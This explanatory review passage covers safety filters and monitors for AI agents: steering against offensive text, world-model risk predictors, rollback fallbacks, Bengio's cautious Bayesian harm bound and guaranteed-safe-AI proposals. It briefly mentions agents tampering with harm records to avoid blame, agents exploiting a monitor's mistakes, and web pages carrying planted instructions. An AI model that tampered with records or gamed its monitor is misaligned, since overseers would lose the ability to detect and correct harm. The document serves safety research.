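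Failure means offensive text. The score ℓ is 0.5 − c, where c is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A second network learns V, the lowest ℓ that the text will reach if nobody intervenes. A negative V therefore predicts that the model will write something offensive if left alone. This is weaker than its meaning for the braking car, because an intervention may still prevent the offensive text.

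When V drops below a threshold, the filter tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one that gives the highest V. It doesn't change the model's parameters or any text that is safe according to V.

With Llama 2, the monitor recognised 98% of the responses that would end up offensive and correctly passed 75% of the others. Across five models, its warnings came 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text on average. Karnik and Bansal then tested the steering on prompts that normally led to offensive responses. It made 54% to 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 30% to 48% for the better of two earlier methods.

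Steering also made responses less relevant to the prompt. In one example, Llama 2 generated a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm. The same classifier supplied the training scores and graded the results, so some responses may have been rated safe only because the classifier missed the problem. The larger obstacle for agents is defining failure, since these experiments covered only offensive language and a tool call can delete a database without containing any.

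### Predicting what an action will do to a computer

Another approach is to predict the effect of a click or command before the agent carries it out. In SafePred, a language model serves as the world model. It describes in words the next screen and any longer-term effect, such as an irreversible obstacle, then lists the rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent receives the prediction and has to revise both its action and its plan.

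Chen and colleagues tested this with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agent obeyed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35% of tasks, up from 22%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions, it obeyed the rules in 98% of tasks, up from 55%.

The evidence about delayed harm is much thinner. Judging by the percentages, 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried a long-term risk, and the agent already obeyed the rules in 41 of them without a filter. With SafePred it obeyed them in all 44, but a general safety prompt achieved the same, although the agent then completed only one of the tasks. (The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%. Its other figures imply 11 out of 44, or 25%.)

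Writing out predictions is also slow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DreamGuard* that SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check, depending on the benchmark. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds because it works more like a robot's world model. It keeps a latent state for the whole series of tool calls and predicts the next state. One output scores the immediate hazard, and another scores risk that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder.

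On held-out runs from its training benchmark, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages match 26/27 and 1/27, so the test was probably small. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it flagged 77% of unsafe runs and 29% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on safe runs, so, as with UNISafe, there is no bound on the miss rate. In a live test with a GPT-5.1 agent, the safety rate was 73%. DreamGuard can stop an action but has no fallback policy to suggest another.

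*SeerGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to phones, predicting the next state of the screen before the agent taps.

### Do the predictions make agents safer?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could request one, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. The table gives the results for digital office work. Each cell shows a score for obeying the rules, then a score for completing the task, both out of 100.

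| Agent | No prediction | Prediction on request | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77 / 84 | 73 / 84 | 85 / 82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 / 88 | 70 / 88 | 72 / 88 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 / 86 | 63 / 84 | 75 / 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73 / 90 | 75 / 83 | 78 / 85 |

The required check made all four agents more obedient, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. Optional predictions made little difference, partly because the agents seldom asked for them.

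Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to the Qwen agent. In one test, they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text but kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. The safety score rose from 85 to 89, while the completion score fell from 82 to 72. They conclude that the agent was not really using the content of the predictions. A simpler interpretation of this result is that the verdict kept the agent safe and the explanation mainly helped it finish its task.

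In another test, they also reversed the verdicts, so the filter blocked actions it predicted to be safe and allowed those it predicted to be risky. The safety score was even higher, at 90, but the completion score was only 14. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is of little use without a completion score.

In the most informative test, the filter ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result instead of a predicted one. The safety score was still only 85, and the completion score was 78. Even when the filter knows exactly what the next step will do, the agent can reach a situation in which every later step is bad. Predicting further ahead could help, but several of the models Zhao and colleagues tested missed many more risks beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy did not reflect these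 misses because most actions are harmless.

A prediction can also be correct but omit a fact needed to judge whether an action is safe. In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent about to install a software update. The world model correctly predicts that the installation will succeed but omits that the update comes from an unverified source. Human reviewers rated 86% of 3,000 predictions by ten open models as plausible. Yet in a larger test of the same models, the outputs for unsafe actions included only 23% to 39% of the evidence needed for the right decision. Similarly, the encoder of a robot's world model can leave a small obstacle out of its representation.

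### What a software agent can fall back on

The easiest fallback is to let the agent try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), when the filter blocks an action, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state. If the filter approves none within a fixed number of attempts, the task ends as a failure. Retrying is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime, such as a shopping cart checking out automatically.

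Undoing an action usually takes preparation. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. A filter depends on its fallback staying available, so it should treat deleting the last backup as dangerous, even if nobody needs the backup yet.

Recovery also depends on someone noticing the mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) mentions an agent that tidies a folder as requested but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. In tests of another agent, *PrecogUI* (2026), about 70% to 73% of the episodes that needed recovery resumed successfully after the agent navigated back or restored a saved state. The paper warns that these figures don't cover effects outside the test environment.

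Restoring a saved state can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays a bill, and then the system restores a state from before the payment. The agent may write a slightly different payment request, which the bank treats as new. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns of such repeated payments and of the return of permissions a user has revoked. It proposes keeping a separate record of irreversible effects, so that the system can look up the earlier result instead of sending the request again. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back.

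A trial run in an isolated copy avoids the need for undo, because the system can throw the copy away. This works well for files and databases, but it cannot show how a customer will respond to an email. If the copy is still connected to the real mail server, the trial also sends a real message.

For some actions, the best available fallback is to compensate for the effect. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The recipient may already have acted on the first message, so this is weaker than undoing the action. Other actions, such as settling a payment or deleting an account's archive, have no fallback. The paper proposes marking these in the interface so that users don't expect an undo button to reverse them.

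When an action has no fallback, the filter has to make the right decision beforehand or ask a person. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. Its default gate asks for approval before calls in the three classes hardest to reverse. The class depends on the system as well as the action, since a deleted file is recoverable only if there is a backup. The class doesn't measure how serious the harm would be. An irreversible payment of one dollar may matter less than an hour-long outage that engineers can fully repair.

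Models are often bad at recognising when to ask the user. Hu and colleagues had models choose between carrying out an action, asking the user and blocking it. On a set of 300 examples, GPT-5.6 asked in only 15% of the cases that called for it, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5%. One web world model never asked in these cases. It let almost no unsafe actions through, but it blocked actions that the user could have approved. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, asked in 88% of these cases, so the problem isn't simply a lack of capability. The models ran with different settings, so the figures are not a fair ranking.

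Asking for approval only helps if the person reads the request, and most testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through. A gate that requires approval for every action it cannot undo may therefore protect less than one that rarely requires approval.

### Training needs a simulator that reports harm

ReGuard's main limitation is that training requires a simulator that reliably detects when harm has occurred. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent have no such simulator. The total in a shopping cart and the distance to an obstacle are easy to calculate, but there is no similar number for a misleading email or a leaked trade secret. A language model would probably have to judge those harms.

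One comparison shows how much this could hurt performance. Two driving models were trained to choose good actions one at a time. One was rewarded for making the same choices as the filter with the true state. The other was rewarded according to a language model's judgment of whether each action would keep the car safe. Training was otherwise the same, but the first model reached the goal in 81.9% of runs and the second in 44.4%.

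The agent also has to fail during training. ReGuard needed 400,000 training iterations for driving and 80,000 for shopping, and the shopping training would place many unwanted orders on a real website. A learned model of the web could replace the simulator, but it would reintroduce the problem of hallucinated escapes that robots have.

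## Bounding the chance of harm when no single model is trusted

A general-purpose agent may edit a spreadsheet, negotiate by email and change a server's settings. No reliable simulator covers all of these tasks, and nobody can list every way they could go wrong. A filter that relies on one learned model instead is exposed to that model's mistakes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes keeping many candidate models of the world and refusing an action if any sufficiently plausible model predicts too much harm.

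They compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a vote could overrule that person. If the committee always uses the highest prediction of harm, it can't underestimate the danger. In practice, some theories are more credible than others, so the method first weighs each one against the evidence.

### Three theories about a folder

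A *theory* here is a model that gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm after every action. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After the data D, its posterior weight is

P(τ | D) = P(τ) P_τ(D) / (sum of the same product over all theories)

where P_τ(D) is the probability the theory gave to what actually happened. A theory that expected the data gains weight and one that didn't loses it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later proposal based on the same idea, also favours simpler theories. It argues that several explanations usually fit the same data, so a system that commits to one of them becomes overconfident.

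Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old folder from a company's server. Three theories about the folder started with equal weight, and evidence has changed those weights.

| What the folder contains | Weight | Chance that deleting it causes harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| Files that a few colleagues still use | 0.25 | 4% | 0.010 |
| The only copy of some customer records | 0.05 | 60% | 0.030 |

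The weighted average is 4.7%, so a filter that averages the theories and tolerates a 10% chance of harm would accept the deletion.

The cautious filter ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is the plausibility cut-off. The top theory always qualifies. The second theory's weight is 0.25 out of a combined 0.95, or 26%, and the third's is 0.05 out of 1, or 5%. The filter then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept.

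| Cut-off α | Theories kept | Highest harm estimate | Decision with a 10% limit | Decision with a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 1% | accept | accept |
| 0.1 | First and second | 4% | accept | refuse |
| 0.01 | All three | 60% | refuse | refuse |

More evidence can change the decision. Suppose the agent looks for a backup of the folder and finds one. The probability of this was 80% under the first two theories and 10% under the third, which allowed for a mislabelled backup. The third theory's weight falls to about 0.007. Even with a cut-off of 0.01, the filter now drops that theory and accepts the deletion at the 10% limit.

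### What the theorems guarantee

Bengio and colleagues' simplest theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. It also assumes that the theories are distinct and countable, and that they include the true theory with a prior weight above zero. The true theory's weight then approaches 1 as data accumulate. From some point on, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does.

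The proof is short. Let w* and h* be the true theory's weight and harm estimate, and w and h those of the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

w*h ≥ wh ≥ w*h*

and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*. In the example, this rule would pick the third theory and refuse the original request. But the theorem doesn't say how much data it takes to reach that point, and in the long run a plain average would converge to the true chance of harm as well.

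An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. The true theory's weight may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δ times its prior weight. To explain why, Bengio and colleagues treat 1 divided by the true theory's weight as a share price. This price doesn't rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. The price therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by waiting for that rise and then selling.

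So if α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the probability that the filter keeps the true theory at every step is at least 1 − δ. As long as the filter keeps that theory, its harm estimate is never too low. In the example, each theory started at 1/3, so a cut-off of 0.01 gives a guarantee of 97%, 0.1 gives 70%, and 0.5 gives none.

This covers all steps at once, whereas an ordinary conformal threshold bounds the miss rate one step at a time. However, it guarantees only that the filter doesn't underestimate an action's risk. The risks of accepted actions still add up, as they do with a probabilistic shield.

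Another bound doesn't require working out which theories to keep. It is the largest product of a theory's weight and the chance of harm it predicts, divided by δ times the true theory's prior weight. For the folder, with δ at 5%, the bound is 0.03 / 0.0167, or about 180%, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known set of features, and its rewards vary randomly around an average equal to the number of those features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, so the computer can calculate every theory's weight exactly. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with high average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the filter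 refuses every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each filter. With α close to 0, the cautious filter refused almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it refused few arms and the machine often exploded. Raising α increased the reward at first, but with a 10% limit on harm, explosions eventually became so frequent that the reward began to fall. For values in between, the filter behaved much like one that averages the theories, sometimes doing better on both safety and reward and sometimes worse on both.

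The experiment therefore shows the trade-off clearly but gives little reason to prefer the cautious filter to the average. With equal prior weights on 1,024 theories, a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below 0.00005, which is probably well inside the range where the filter refuses nearly everything.

A second test measured how often the filter's estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. When the true chance of an explosion was 50%, the filter usually underestimated it at these values of α.

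### World model, specification and verifier

The cautious bound could be one part of a larger scheme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems in which three components check the agent. A world model predicts the effects of the agent's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the agent meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For the braking car, these components are the dynamics, the failure set and the calculation of V. Instead of using a neural network as the world model, engineers could write it by hand, or a language model could write it as a program for people to inspect.

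Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. Most world models in robot filters are trained black-box simulators, which are at level 1 of 5. An ordinary-language specification interpreted by a black-box model, such as the judge in a tool-call gate, is at level 2 of 7. They want a verifier at level 8 or above out of 10, meaning one that can quantify the remaining risk after a finite amount of checking.

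Even a perfect proof applies only to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a backup system takes over and brings the machine to a safe state. Engineers can also authorise the agent for a limited time, which shortens the period the verifier has to check.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Bengio now leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is developing a system called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how it would work as a filter. A single predictor learns to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true. The filter asks it for the probability of harm if the system releases an output, p₁, and if it withholds the output, p₀. It withholds the output if

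log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

reaches a set threshold. A rise from 1% to 2% scores 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% scores only 0.04, so the filter is most sensitive to increases in small risks. It uses one probability that already combines all the theories. This makes it closer to the averaging filter than to the cautious one. For the folder, it would start from 4.7% and not 60%.

The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself might learn to hide harm. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so Bengio and colleagues argue that it is very unlikely to develop the coordinated errors a harmful plan would need. They illustrate this with a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the filter made 100 mistakes about each user. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

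The theorem doesn't assume independence, but its bound is the product of two quantities that nobody can compute directly in practice. It also leaves out harm that a single mistaken prediction could cause, which is a serious gap for software agents because they can destroy a company's records with one call.

Much of Scientist AI is still a plan. The paper sets requirements for preparing the training data but gives no complete algorithm for it. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the experiments to test the assumptions are still only proposals. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models.

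Dalrymple's scheme also has a funded programme, Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme was going to pay for a dedicated machine-learning team, but ARIA dropped the plan shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). The programme's leaders thought they would probably select no team, because they expected ordinary progress in frontier models to soon supply many of the needed capabilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has concentrated on tools and their use in cybersecurity since May 2026.

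### Four objections

The theorems require the true theory to be in the set, and for the real world it almost certainly isn't. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two false theories. The probability of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second. The first theory has a weight of 98% whenever heads are ten tosses ahead, and the second does whenever tails are ten ahead. Both will happen again and again, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.05 would keep discarding one false theory in favour of the other.

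They reply that with independent data, the weight ends up on the theories closest to the truth, so a nearly correct theory can stand in for the correct one. But "closest" here means closest in predicting the observations, and a theory might predict almost everything that happens on the server and still be wrong about the one folder that matters. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the work, treats this assumption as the next problem for research.

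Dalrymple and colleagues answer a related objection, that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is reasonable for deliberate harm but hardly applies to accidents, since an agent can delete the wrong folder without an accurate model of anything.

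Someone also has to define harm. The 2024 method doesn't need a written rule, but it does need data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that data to future work. They handle vague definitions by treating each interpretation of "harm" as part of a theory. If one plausible interpretation includes deleting a colleague's drafts, the cautious filter takes it into account. This doesn't help with a harm that no theory includes, such as violating the household constraints that nobody thought to state.

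One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system *records* harm. Accurate records can't distinguish the two theories, so an agent might learn that it can avoid blame by tampering with the records. With a low enough cut-off, the filter will probably keep both theories. It can then refuse the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

A third objection is that nobody can compute the posterior for a realistic set of theories. There were 1,024 theories of the slot machine, but a single theory of everything an office agent might affect would be too large to write down. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the weights, and looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. But they acknowledge that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder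 than approximating the weights. A neural network can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar action, and the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes. The 2026 paper proposes wider safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, but leaves the size of the approximation error to future work.

The last objection is that so much caution could make the agent useless. Suppose a theory matches the true one on everything the agent can observe but also predicts that sending any email causes hidden harm. Observations can't distinguish the two theories, so their relative weight never changes. If they started with equal weight, no cut-off can remove the false theory without also removing the true one, so any filter that keeps the true theory will block every email.

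Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. Demonstrations would help if the theory predicted that the mentor would avoid sending emails, because each email the mentor sent would then be evidence against the theory. But there may be no demonstrations of unusual actions, which are the ones a filter is most needed for.

### Settling for narrower tasks

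All four objections are weaker when the task is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues call some tasks "low-hanging fruit" because they don't need a complex specification or world model. Examples include building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Another narrow task is translating a program between programming languages, where the verifier has to check that both versions do the same thing. Researchers have solved some simple cases, but Dalrymple and colleagues say the general problem needs much more work. ARIA's target domains include secure software, energy grids and clinical trial design, which are much better described than the work of a general office assistant.

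A well-described setting also allows caution without a list of theories. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) shows how to calculate the highest probability of an unsafe run that is consistent with what is known. Suppose an agent can leak a file only if two security labels are both wrong, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of a leak would be 1%. But one misunderstanding could cause both errors, so without evidence of independence the worst case is 10%.

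Narrow checks of this kind could apply whenever a general-purpose agent releases code or opens a confidential file, just as a tool-call gate can enforce a spending cap exactly. The rest of the agent's work would still depend on fallible judgement. For example, no comparable check exists for an email that misleads its reader with only true statements.
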